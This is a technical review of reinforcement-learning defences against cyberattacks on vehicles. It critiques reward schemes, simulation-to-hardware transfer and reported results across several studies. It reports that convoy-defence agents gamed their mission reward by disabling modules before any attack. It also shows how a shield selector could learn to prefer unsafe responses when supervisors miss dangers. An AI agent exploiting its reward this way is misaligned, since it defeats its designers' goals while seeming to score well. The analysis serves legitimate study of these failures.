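An agent has more information to act on if it can remember earlier messages. *Adaptive Intrusion Mitigation in Software-Defined Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kurunathan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with their surroundings. It uses a memory network to pick up patterns that develop over several messages. It also uses an actor-critic method, in which an "actor" chooses whether to flag, block or monitor traffic and a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can favour responses that turn out better than expected.

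Kurunathan and colleagues report high detection accuracy and sensitivity, and say that the system's confidence in its decisions increased over time. These measures concern how well the system recognises attacks, and a system that recognises every attack could still block a message that the brakes need in order to work.

Driving context enters in the work of Shafiq, Irshad and Sajjad (2026), in *A Risk-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection*. They calculate a risk score from the probability of an attack (P), the importance of the affected control unit (C), the vehicle's speed (V) and its safety state (S):

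R = αP + βC + γV + δS

The four weights add up to 1. The agent receives this score together with the speed and the status of the affected system. It can monitor, slow down communication, isolate a control unit, enter safe mode or make an emergency stop, so its options include changes to the car's motion that Yoon and colleagues left out.

Because the formula adds its terms, a fast car can have a considerable risk score even when the detector gives an attack probability of zero. Multiplying the probability by the possible harm, as in pL, would give zero in that case. In the tests, normal traffic mostly scored between 0.25 and 0.40 and attacks between 0.70 and 1.00, which suggests that the attack probability had a large effect on the score.

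Shafiq and colleagues used network traffic recorded from a real car, but the recordings lacked driving data, so they simulated the speeds and safety states and assigned the importance of each control unit themselves. In the simulation, the trained agent's average "damage cost" was 0.1781, about 55% lower than the 0.3927 for a policy that monitored without intervening. Their detector made no mistakes on the 4,200 test sequences, so a rule such as "enter safe mode at every alarm" would have been a more demanding comparison.

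They also report a total processing time of about 0.02 milliseconds per sequence. The published timings imply that at least the detector's part of this figure is a batch average, since a batch took 2.842 milliseconds and the detector's time per sequence is that number divided by 256. This average may not reflect the delay in a car, which has to deal with each alarm as it arrives.

### A convoy that needs two responses in order

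The Co-Decyber project uses several cooperating agents. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (2024), Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a military convoy in which an automated vehicle follows a crewed one. An attacker takes over a module in the leading vehicle and sends false positions to its navigation system, so the convoy heads for the wrong destination.

The vehicle has to block the false messages first and then reset its navigation system. The system has a filter that rejects positions too far from its current estimate. Once the false messages have shifted that estimate, the filter may reject the true position even after the messages are blocked. An agent that considers only the latest alarm and the immediate benefit could easily miss the reset.

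Cheah and colleagues rewarded the outcome of the mission instead of individual responses. A vehicle earned 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and nothing for failing to arrive. This avoided having to score every defence, but it also meant that switching equipment off carried no penalty. All the agents learned early in training to disable or block modules at the start, before any attack. The attack then never happened, and other agents learned to do nothing.

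The researchers then improved the training data and told agents which modules were already isolated. They also plan to reward agents for keeping systems available. A penalty term like the one Yoon and colleagues use would have a similar effect. With their weights, an agent earns 0.11 per step in quiet periods for applying an unnecessary access control list, compared with 0.33 for doing nothing.

The policy that two of the agents learned is short enough to print:

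| Agent | Input | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No alarm | Isolate the media module |
| Isolation | Attack from the first GPS module | Isolate the distance sensor |
| Isolation | Attack from the second GPS module | Isolate that module |
| Navigation reset | Anything | Reset the navigation system |

The second row is a mistake, and it led to a score of zero. The first row still isolates a module when nothing is wrong. An engineer would probably question both rows in a hand-written table. Printing a learned policy allows the same check, but only when the policy has few inputs.

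In the other cases, the pair of agents reached the full 5 points. Several agents working alone also did so every time, perhaps because they blocked the attacker before the attack began. Each score was the highest reward at any single step of a run, averaged over runs. Cheah and colleagues scripted both the attacker and the detector, varied the delay before the alarm, and compared the agents with a vehicle whose defences were disabled. Training was sensitive to its settings, and often only one of 50 combinations gave good results.

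### An attacker whose intentions stay hidden

*Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (Shah, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a detector can identify the attack. The simulated attacker is in one of four modes (harmless, probing, attacking or evading detection) and changes its behaviour in response to the defence. The agent observes only signs in the network traffic, such as a sudden burst of messages, and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each mode.

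The agent can monitor, raise an alert, throttle network traffic or isolate a suspect, with penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively. An active attack does 8 units of damage per step under monitoring, 5.5 after an alert, 3 under throttling and 1 under isolation. If the suspect is either harmless or actively attacking, and only the current step counts, monitoring is best when the probability of an attack is below 2%, throttling from 2% to 5%, and isolation above 5%. Isolation has a small penalty here because the penalty does not depend on what the isolated vehicle is doing on the road.

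The simulation covered an urban network with 50 to 150 vehicles and four roadside units. Shah and colleagues tested each method in 80 episodes for each of ten random starting points, and measured damage as well as the quality of communication:

| Method | Total damage | Harmless cases that received an intrusive response |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 120 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 88 | 10% |
| PPO without a belief | 52 | 6% |
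| PPO with a standard Bayesian belief | 36 | 4% |
| PPO with the new belief method | 28 | 3% |

Of the five studies, only this one reports a comparison with written rules, but those rules used fixed thresholds for unusual traffic and did not use the Bayesian belief. A fairer comparison would use rules that combine that belief with hand-calculated thresholds like the 2% and 5% above.

The new method stores the belief as complex numbers, whose squared magnitudes give the probabilities. This mathematics comes from quantum theory, but the method runs on an ordinary computer. Before the method applies each new observation, a matrix redistributes the numbers among the four modes. Without that matrix, the squared magnitudes would follow a standard Bayesian update. An exact Bayesian belief already contains all the information the observations provide about the attacker, so the improvement from 36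 to 28 suggests that the Bayesian version was inexact or that its agent had not finished learning.

The reported figures also raise doubts. The variance of the damage is 12 for the Bayesian version and 6 for the new one in the results table, but in the discussion it falls from 37.054 to 3.636. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the published damage values and attacker behaviour. If the agent isolates the suspect at every step, and isolation counts as strong defensive pressure, the damage over 200 steps should be just under 80 units, but the reported total is 28. Shah and colleagues limit their claims to the simulation and call for tests with real hardware. Another project has taken that step with a trained agent on a military ground vehicle.

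## A trained agent on a military ground vehicle

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) owns a THeMIS, a driverless tracked military vehicle made in Estonia. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a simple simulator to respond to attacks on the vehicle. They then tried the agents in a more realistic simulator and finally ran them on the vehicle itself.

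The agent's mission is to get the vehicle to a given point within a time limit. An attacker who got in through a part compromised before delivery keeps altering components along the way. Madsen and colleagues assume that a separate detector notices each attack. They want the vehicle to choose its own response because an operation centre could not help a military vehicle that had no radio link or had to stay silent to avoid discovery. They based the mission on THeMIS vehicles sent to Ukraine, seven of which were set up to evacuate casualties and seven to clear routes.

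### Why trials on real vehicles are rare

Reinforcement learning needs many practice runs. FFI's realistic simulator works in real time, and one run takes one to two minutes, so 1,000 runs would take 17 to 33 hours. The simple simulator can complete 1,000 runs of the faster learning method in at most a couple of minutes. Training on a real vehicle would be no faster than in the realistic simulator, and an untrained agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

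Some attacks could also break components, so in earlier work on the same vehicle, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues tried their attacks in a simulator first and ran only some of them on the vehicle (*Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*). They expected that choosing and carrying out a response would probably be the hardest part of the project.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add the cost of hardware, the need for people to supervise it and the difficulty of repeating a test under identical conditions. But simulators are never exact, and a policy can score well by exploiting their errors. The review measures the result as a performance gap:

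G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the expected total reward of the same policy π, in simulation and in reality. Calculating G requires a measurement on the real machine, which few cyber defence projects have made. Cheah and colleagues note that defences using several cooperating agents have rarely gone beyond theory.

### Components and actions

Madsen and colleagues ran two experiments, the second with more components and more actions:

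| | Experiment 1 | Added in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Brake, generator, high-voltage system | Heading, noise, trajectory |
| Actions | Turn on, turn off, do nothing | Publish the correct heading, noise or trajectory |

Each component is either on or off, and the vehicle is driving, stationary or at its goal. In the first experiment, an attack flips the setting of one randomly chosen component. If the generator goes off or the brake comes on, the vehicle stops, and the agent has to reverse the change before the vehicle can continue.

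This is a small problem. Three components with two settings each, combined with three vehicle states, give at most 24 situations. Six components give at most 192.

### What the agent earns

The agent receives points at every step, depending on whether the vehicle is moving and whether the agent intervenes:

| Situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Driving, agent does nothing | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Driving, agent does anything else | Penalty of 10 |
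| Stationary, agent takes an action | −1 |
| Stationary, agent does nothing | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Vehicle reaches the goal | 50, once |
| Time runs out | −10, once |

The penalty of 10 is meant to stop the agent from intervening when nothing is wrong, as Cheah and colleagues' agents did. When nothing is wrong, waiting earns the agent 2 points, while acting loses it 9, or 10 if the vehicle also forfeits its point for driving. A needless action therefore leaves the agent at least 11 points worse off, which is more than it earns in five steps of normal driving.

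The penalty would also make an agent less likely to act if its observations didn't show whether the vehicle needed help. Leaving a stopped vehicle alone for one extra step loses 2 points, provided the vehicle still arrives in time. If a needless action loses 11 points, the agent should act only when the probability that something is wrong is above 11/13, or about 85%. This situation doesn't arise in the simulator, because the agent has information on whether the vehicle is driving.

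Madsen and colleagues recognise that a response can harm components, but their reward scheme counts only needless actions. Every action on a stationary vehicle earns −1, whether it corrects a heading or restarts a generator. Kaasen and colleagues warn that switching a generator on and off rapidly can cause mechanical stress and physical damage. If an attacker keeps turning the generator off and the agent keeps turning it back on, the agent does half of the switching.

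The reward also gives little weight to completing the mission. An agent that arrives receives 60 points more than one that runs out of time, which is about the total penalty for five or six needless actions.

### A table and a network

The researchers compared two learning methods. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow from that action. After each step, the agent corrects the entry:

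Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the maximum is the highest entry for the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the entry, and γ is the discount factor. Madsen and colleagues tried several values and settled on α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

Suppose all entries start at zero and the vehicle is driving. If the agent turns something off and receives −9, the entry for that action becomes 0.1 × −9 = −0.9. If it does nothing and receives 2, the entry for doing nothing becomes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. After one trial of each, doing nothing looks better. With no attacks, the entry for doing nothing would approach 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

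Yoon and colleagues also used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network. This is useful when there are too many situations to list. Here the table would need at most 24 × 3 = 72 entries in the first experiment and 192 × 6 = 1,152 in the second, which any computer can store.

### Scores far below an undisturbed run

In the tests of both methods, the goal was 800 steps away, the time limit was 1,800 steps and the chance of an attack was 10%. An undisturbed run would earn 2 × 800 + 50 = 1,650 points. The trained agents' average scores were all negative. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the lowest possible average score if every test had reached the goal and the agent had never acted needlessly.

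| Experiment and method | Mean reward | Mean steps | Training time | Lowest mean without failures or needless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Q-learning | −181.46 | 1,610.40 | 25.82 seconds | 29 |
| 1, DQN | −107.67 | 1,586.74 | 23.27 minutes | 77 |
| 2, Q-learning | −409.95 | 1,760.32 | 28.65 seconds | −271 |
| 2, DQN | −262.22 | 1,742.19 | 23.89 minutes | −234 |

The first row shows how the last column is calculated. A successful run of 1,610 steps has 800 steps of driving and 810 steps standing still. If the agent did nothing for all 810, it would still earn 1,600 − 1,620 + 50 = 30 points, or 29 with the unrounded average. In every row, the agents scored lower than the figure in the last column, so under the published rewards they must have missed the goal in some tests, acted while the vehicle was driving normally, or both. The average number of steps is below the limit, so some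 runs succeeded, but Madsen and colleagues give no success rates.

Part of the loss may have come from random actions. The researchers describe the tested DQN as "epsilon-greedy", meaning that it sometimes picks an action at random to explore. If it kept exploring during the tests, it would have triggered the 10-point penalty repeatedly.

The averages also don't match the paper's statement that each covers three test episodes. All the rewards and step counts are whole numbers, so an average of three must end in .00, .33 or .67, but only one of the eight averages does. The tests may have included more episodes than the paper reports.

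Madsen and colleagues suggest that the DQN did better because it explored more. It trained for 1.8 million steps, while Q-learning trained for 1,000 episodes that could end early. But if those episodes were as long as the test episodes, Q-learning trained for about 1.6 million steps in the first experiment and almost 1.8 million in the second, only slightly fewer than the DQN.

### What a simple rule might earn

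The researchers compared their Q-learning agents only with random choice, in a setting where the chance of an attack was 90%. The agents did better, which shows that they had learned something. Like Yoon and colleagues, the researchers did not test a hand-written policy, such as the obvious one of restoring the altered component and otherwise doing nothing.

Nobody has published a score for that rule, but the reward scheme allows a rough estimate. Assume that the detector always identifies the altered component, that every attack stops the vehicle, and that one action repairs the damage in one step. With a 10% chance of an attack at each of the 800 driving steps, the vehicle would stop about 80 times. The rule would earn

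1,600 − 80 + 50 = 1,570 points

and reach the goal in about 880 steps. If attacks could also strike during repairs, the score would fall only to about 1,561.

Slower repairs would not change the ranking. If each repair took ten steps, the vehicle would stand still for 800 steps and arrive at step 1,600, about as late as the trained agents in the first experiment. The rule would still earn 850 points, while those agents earned −181 and −108.

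The real simulator may have been harder than these assumptions imply. For example, "turn on" does not name a component, and an agent that switched on the wrong one would need more steps to correct the mistake. Even so, the estimate is so far above the reported scores that the test should have included the written rule.

### Two days on the vehicle

Madsen and colleagues then moved the trained agents to the realistic simulator. They report that both methods succeeded there, but give no scores. The simulator represented switching off the generator by sending the vehicle a message to stop, and switching it back on by sending an instruction to resume its route. The physical trial used the same model, so a "generator attack" on the real vehicle appears to have been a stop command rather than a loss of power.

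The trial lasted two days, the first spent mostly on debugging. The agents' commands reached the vehicle, which seemed to change modes immediately. On the second day, the vehicle set off at high speed, then stopped completely when an attack arrived. It kept lurching between accelerating and braking as attacks and responses followed one another.

After each command to drive, the vehicle's tracks took a moment to begin accelerating, and by then another attack might have arrived. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this delay made the vehicle behave differently from the simulation. The ride would have been rough for a casualty on board, and the reward scheme has no penalty for a rough ride.

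The researchers consider the trial a success because it showed their approach working on a real vehicle. They did not measure how well the agents met the mission's objective, and they did not compare the two learning methods on the vehicle, so the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues define is unknown. The paper's discussion says that the transfer succeeded for both methods in both experiments and all three environments, but its conclusion says that "most" of the agents transferred successfully.

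The trial showed that an agent trained in a simple simulator can exchange commands with a military vehicle and make it stop and go. The broader claim that reinforcement learning is viable for cyber defence on such a vehicle would need evidence that the agent helps the vehicle complete its mission.

### Experiments that measured the outcome

In 2023, researchers had already tested a trained agent on PASTA, a Toyota testbed that combines real car control units with simulated vehicle physics. The agent allowed or blocked each message from one control unit. To measure its effect on driving, the researchers compared the car's speed over time with its speed in an undisturbed run. The agent scored 90% on this measure, a simple rule about message timing scored 41%, and a timing rule tailored to the situation scored 98%. The researchers expected the tailored rule to do badly if the attack changed.

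That agent had learned from traffic recorded on the testbed. Another agent, which the team trained in a simulator, performed poorly on the hardware. They suspected the cause was small differences between the two, such as drift in the order and timing of messages. Timing also differed between simulation and reality on the THeMIS, but there the delay was in the tracks.

Transfer from simulation can work better than this. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, trained a policy in simulation to help drones and rovers recover when an attacker interferes with one of their sensors. On real vehicles, it recovered from more than 90% of attacks and kept to mission limits, such as a minimum altitude, in 90% of cases. Its reward depends on how closely the vehicle keeps to each limit, so the agent can learn to correct its course before breaking one. A version that took control only after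 an alarm trained four times faster than one that was always in control, and recovered the vehicle three times faster. SpecGuard does not cover attacks on software and internal communication, the kind Madsen and colleagues studied.

For those attacks, the closest model for a better test is a study of an office-style computer network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) compared trained agents with a hand-written policy and human operators on a virtual network. The task was to keep an automated attacker out of the machines while disrupting legitimate use as little as possible. Overall, the trained agents defended the network more efficiently than the hand-written policy and came closest to the human operators. A similar comparison on the THeMIS would also have to record whether the vehicle arrived,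 how long it took and how much wear the responses caused.

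## RAIL: blending protective control with a learned driving policy

RAIL adjusts a car's steering and acceleration over a continuous range, whereas most of the agents described so far choose from a list of separate actions, such as isolating a control unit or releasing a brake. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) presented the system in *RAIL* at a vehicle security conference in August. Their January preprint, *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, contains the formulas and the experiments, which were all run in simulation.

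RAIL trains a policy that drives the car and a selector that chooses a protective response, called a shield. Ten times a second, the driving policy outputs a steering angle of up to 0.35 radians (20 degrees) to either side and an acceleration between −4.0 and 2.5 m/s². The software then calculates a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.3 or lower, the car carries out the command unchanged. If it is higher, the selector picks a shield, which calculates a safer command, and the car carries out a mixture of the two commands. A human supervisor can override the result at any time.

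### Three warning signs

The first warning sign compares the planned path with the one the car is actually following. Curvature, κ, is one divided by the radius of a turn, so a bend with a radius of 50 m has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The software calculates the car's actual curvature by dividing its rate of turning by its speed. False steering commands or a steering fault would create a mismatch:

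r_P = σ(|κ_plan − κ_exec| / κ_max)

Here κ_max is the largest feasible curvature, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because σ(0) is 0.5, the printed formula gives a warning value of 0.5 to a car that follows its path perfectly. A mismatch as large as κ_max gives only 0.73. Wasif and colleagues say small errors score near zero, so their software presumably shifts and stretches the function in a way the formula omits.

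The test results also suggest this. With the printed formula, the combined score could never fall below 0.15. Its average in the tests was 0.15, so the other two signs would have had to stay at zero throughout. Removing the path sign should also have removed that minimum, but the average rose slightly, to 0.17. Anyone rebuilding RAIL would need the missing values.

The second sign is time to collision:

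r_T = exp(−d/(τv))

Here d is the distance to the most threatening object, v is the speed at which the car is closing in on it, and τ sets the time scale. The preprint does not give a value for τ. If it were 2 seconds, an object 20 metres ahead with a closing speed of 10 m/s would give a value of 0.37. At 5 metres, half a second from impact, the value would be 0.78. This sign rises with closing speed, as it should, whereas REACT's speed term could make a risky restart more likely on a motorway.

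The third sign looks for unusual readings from the lidar's 72 beams. The software compares the readings, z, with their average μ and covariance Σ in undisturbed driving:

m = √((z − μ)ᵀ(Σ + εI)⁻¹(z − μ))

r_L = σ((m − μ_m)/δ_m)

The quantity m is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the readings are. A 5-metre error adds little to m on a beam that normally varies by 10 metres, but a lot on a very steady beam. The covariance also accounts for beams that usually change together, and the small term εI keeps the calculation stable. This formula does include a shift, μ_m, which must be well above the usual value of m, or ordinary readings would also score around 0.5. The sign detects rare readings whatever their cause, so either an attack or an unfamiliar road layout might raise it.

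### One strong sign may not be enough

RAIL combines the signs with a "noisy-OR", a formula for the probability that at least one of several independent causes is present. With the published weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3r_P)(1 − 0.4r_T)(1 − 0.3r_L)

If each sign is either at zero or at its maximum of 1, the results are:

| Signs at maximum | Score | Above the threshold of 0.3? |
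|---|---|---|
| Path mismatch only | 0.3 | No |
| Unusual lidar readings only | 0.3 | No |
| Time to collision only | 0.4 | Yes |
| Path mismatch and lidar | 0.51 | Yes |
| Time to collision and either other sign | 0.58 | Yes |
| All three | 0.706 | Yes |

Wasif and colleagues write that a single high-confidence anomaly, such as a sudden fall in the time to collision, is enough to raise the score. Any of the signs can raise the score, but only a sudden fall in the time to collision can trigger a response by itself.

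A path sign of 0.95 contributes 0.285, so a time-to-collision value of just over 0.05 is enough to take the total past the threshold. With τ at 2 seconds, a vehicle about six seconds away would produce that value. On an empty road there may be no such vehicle, so a false steering command could take the car off the road without triggering a shield.

Time to collision can trigger a response on its own only when r_T exceeds 0.75, meaning impact is less than 0.29τ away. With τ at 2 seconds, that is 0.58 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop at RAIL's maximum braking of 4 m/s², so it would have to start braking at least 1.25 seconds before the predicted impact. For time to collision alone to trigger the response in time, τ would have to be about 4.3 seconds or more.

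Adding the risks with the same weights never gives a lower score than RAIL's formula, although Wasif and colleagues also argue that their formula avoids the underestimates that come from adding. The sum, 0.3r_P + 0.4r_T + 0.3r_L, reaches 1 when all three signs are at their maximum. A single sign cannot raise RAIL's score very high because Wasif and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, which a noisy-OR does not need. Dropping that requirement or lowering the threshold would let any strong sign trigger a response, but it would also cause more unnecessary responses.

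### How the selector learns which shield to use

RAIL's shields include one that restrains the steering, one that adds braking and one that caps the speed. They are pre-defined, like the responses the researchers criticise in earlier work, but RAIL learns which one to use and how strongly to apply it.

The selector is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It makes a choice based on the current situation and learns from the result, but it doesn't plan further steps. This method may suit a braking or steering correction that works within seconds. It would suit Cheah and colleagues' convoy less well, because the vehicle there had to block false messages before resetting its navigation system.

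The context c contains the three warning values. Each shield k has its own list of weights, θ_k, and the selector calculates a score θ_k·c for it. It then picks shield k with probability

p(k) = exp(θ_k·c) / Σ exp(θ_j·c)

In an invented example, the warning values are 0.9 for path mismatch, 0.2 for time to collision and 0.1 for lidar. Each shield has a weight of 3 on one warning value and zero on the others, so the steering, braking and speed shields score 2.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The selector picks them with probabilities of about 82%, 10% and 7%. This randomness lets the selector keep testing alternatives, and the researchers reduce it as training progresses.

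If the supervisor does not take over within a set period, the shield's feedback is 1 minus a small penalty that grows with the difference between its command and the driving policy's. The software then moves that shield's weights towards c in proportion to the feedback. With feedback of 0.9 and a learning step of 0.1, the steering shield's probability in the example rises from 82.4% to 83.5%.

The update does not change the other shields' weights and, as described, does not compare the result with what those shields might have achieved. An adequate shield that gains weight early could therefore keep a higher weight than a better one. False alarms can also increase a shield's weight, because a supervisor has no reason to take over when there is no danger.

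### Mixing two commands

Once the selector has chosen a shield, RAIL combines the driving policy's command a with the shield's command ã:

u = (1 − α)a + αã

The authority α ranges from 0, which leaves the policy in control, to 1, which gives full control to the shield. Suppose the policy's command is to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the shield's is to brake at 3 m/s². With α at 0.25 the car holds its speed, and with α at 0.75 it brakes at 2 m/s².

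Blending makes a weak alarm less disruptive. REACT must either restart a control unit or leave it running, while RAIL can respond to a doubtful warning with a slight correction. However, a shield that guarantees safety when it has full control may not do so when it is only partly applied.

Authority grows with the risk score, but the preprint does not give the formula. The software smooths the score over time before calculating α, and limits how quickly the command can change. This avoids jerky driving but delays the response. For example, if smoothing gave the newest reading 30% of the weight, and the score jumped from 0 to 0.4 and stayed there, the smoothed score would be 0.12 at the first reading and would pass 0.3 only at the fourth, three-tenths of a second later.

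### Training on takeovers and near misses

Like Yoon and colleagues' agents, the driving policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards entropy in the policy's actions. The reward function penalizes collisions and human takeovers and rewards keeping the risk score low, so the policy can learn from a near miss without a collision or takeover.

RAIL stores each step of driving in a replay buffer, from which it later draws training examples. Each record contains the situation, the command the car carried out, the reward and the situation that followed, along with the original command, the warning values and the chosen shield. RAIL also logs the sign with the largest weighted value, which could help explain the response.

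The software assigns each record a priority, and the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority raised to a power. The priority depends on the risk score, whether the supervisor took over, and how far the result differed from the policy's prediction. That difference is the kind of error shown in square brackets in the Q-learning formula.

For example, suppose the buffer holds 1,000 ordinary steps with a priority of 1 and 10 takeover steps with a priority of 100. If priorities are raised to the power of one half, each takeover step is ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary step, and takeovers make up about 9% of the training examples instead of 1%. Correction weights reduce the influence of each frequently drawn record, so that the policy does not learn as if takeovers were that common on the road.

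### Small gains in normal driving

The main tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with junctions, roundabouts, obstacles and other traffic. RAIL trained for 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes of simulated driving. Wasif and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning without a human, with safety-constrained versions and with other methods that learn from human intervention. HACO and HAIM-DRL belong to the last group. The table gives averages with standard deviations, which the researchers say cover five training runs:

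| Method | Training steps | Reward per trip | Violations per trip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 305.41 ± 14.23 | 4.12 ± 1.24 | 0.67 ± 0.12 |
| SAC | 1 million | 384.56 ± 37.5 | 0.87 ± 1.47 | 0.83 ± 0.32 |
| Safety-constrained SAC | 1 million | 352.46 ± 108.78 | 0.78 ± 0.58 | 0.71 ± 0.79 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 350.01 ± 9.72 | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 354.34 ± 11.08 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
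| RAIL | 30,000 | 360.65 ± 23.06 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Human driver | None | 388.16 ± 45.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |

RAIL's nearest competitor was HAIM-DRL, which had the same success rate. RAIL earned 6.31 more reward, but with five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 11.4. RAIL's violations were also only negligibly lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.76, but varied much less between runs. RAIL did slightly worse on disturbance, the share of steps with uncomfortable acceleration, at 0.0027 compared with 0.0023.

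Human supervision made a much larger difference. RAIL had about 29 safety violations during its entire training, while SAC had about 2,780 and PPO about 27,500. But HACO and HAIM-DRL each had about 30, so the reduction cannot be attributed to RAIL's new components. The comparison also leaves out some recent work, such as *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), in which people used a gaming steering wheel to correct an agent in MetaDrive.

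In the January results, the human driver completed every trip, while RAIL completed 85% and committed 25 times as many violations. According to the abstract of the August version, however, RAIL "matches expert-level success". A MetaDrive trip ends when the car first collides or leaves the road, so at most 15% of RAIL's trips can have ended that way. Most of its violations must therefore have been lane departures that did not end the trip.

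The researchers also tested RAIL in CARLA, another driving simulator, after 8,000 training steps. It completed 41% of trips, compared with 38% for HAIM-DRL and 35% for HACO. It had 12.38 safety violations, slightly more than HAIM-DRL's 11.25 and HACO's 12.14. PPO had 80.84 even after 500,000 steps. The preprint reports no spread for these figures, so RAIL's three-point lead in completed trips may be due to chance.

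### Larger gains under attack

One of the two attacks alters the driving policy's commands. For five seconds in every 30, it adds an error to either the steering or the acceleration of up to half the full scale, which is about 10 degrees for steering. Wasif and colleagues call this CAN injection, but they add the error directly to the command and do not simulate messages on a CAN bus.

The other attack creates a phantom obstacle four metres ahead by replacing some lidar readings with short distances, again for five seconds in every 30. The phantom affects both the lidar sign and the time to collision, so the two signs are not independent, although a noisy-OR assumes they are. A shield that brakes hard for the phantom might also do what the attacker wants.

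| Method | Success, control attack | Takeovers, control attack | Attack success, control attack | Success, lidar attack | Takeovers, lidar attack | Attack success, lidar attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| HAIM-DRL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

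Under the control attack, RAIL had a takeover rate of 37%, compared with 74% for HAIM-DRL. It also cut the attack's success rate by 48%, a result Wasif and colleagues highlight in their August abstract. The gain in completed trips was much smaller, from 62% to 68%. The preprint again doesn't report how much the results varied. If the completion rate varied as much as it did in normal driving, the six-point gain could easily be chance, but chance would be a less likely explanation for the drop in takeovers.

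The attack success rates also conflict with the trip success rates. A successful trip has no collision and stays on the road, while a successful attack ends in a collision or off the road, so the two rates should not add up to more than 1 for the same trips. Under the control attack, they add up to 1.27 for HAIM-DRL, 1.33 for HACO and 1.02 for RAIL. The researchers elsewhere define a successful attack as a crash or road departure within three seconds after a burst, so different figures may use different definitions.

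The attacks started at random times but did not adapt to RAIL's defences. SLEIGHT, a system described in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), learned to push drones off course undetected, evading two published detectors more than 90% of the time. An attacker who learned RAIL's threshold could similarly try to raise only the path or lidar sign.

### What changes when a component is removed

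Wasif and colleagues also removed RAIL's components one at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Violations per trip | Disturbance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 22.8 km/h |
| No path sign | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 22.7 km/h |
| No time-to-collision sign | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 22.5 km/h |
| No lidar sign | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 23.3 km/h |
| Fixed shields | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 19.7 km/h |
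| Equal weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 20.4 km/h |
| No penalty for strong shields | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 16.6 km/h |

The results for full RAIL match those for normal driving, so these tests evidently did not include attacks. They show that time to collision matters most in ordinary traffic, but not how much the path and lidar signs help against the tampering those signs were designed to detect. With equal weights, any one sign at its maximum would alone produce a score of 0.333 and trigger a response. The equal-weight version did slightly worse in normal driving, but it might do better under attack.

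Testing RAIL with fixed shields allows a rare comparison between learned selection and a written rule. Learning raised the success rate from 79% to 85% and reduced violations from 1.10 to 0.75 per trip. This is better evidence for a learned choice than Yoon and colleagues' comparison with random defence. But the preprint does not specify the fixed rule, so a better one might perform as well as learning.

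Removing the penalty for strong shields produced the fewest violations and the slowest driving. Fewer trips succeeded, perhaps because some reached the time limit of 1,000 steps (100 seconds). The penalty therefore reduces safety a little in exchange for more progress, and the designers choose its size.

### A missed danger counts as a success

The selector treats the absence of a takeover as success, but a supervisor may also fail to take over because they noticed the danger too late or trusted the car too much. Taken literally, the feedback rule would reward a shield even if the car crashed before anyone took over. The published description includes a collision penalty for the driving policy but not for the selector.

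Suppose a gentle shield leaves the car in danger 30% of the time and has an effort penalty of 0.02, while a stronger shield always removes the danger but has a penalty of 0.12. If the supervisor detects every danger and takes over, the average reward is 1 − 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.68 for the gentle shield and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 for the strong one, so the selector learns to choose the strong shield. If the supervisor detects only 30% of the dangers, the gentle shield's average reward rises to 1 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.89. The selector then learns to choose the gentle shield, even though it still leaves the car in danger 30% of the time.

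Overly cautious supervisors can also distort the feedback. If they take over while a shield is handling a danger correctly, the selector counts its choice of that shield as a failure.

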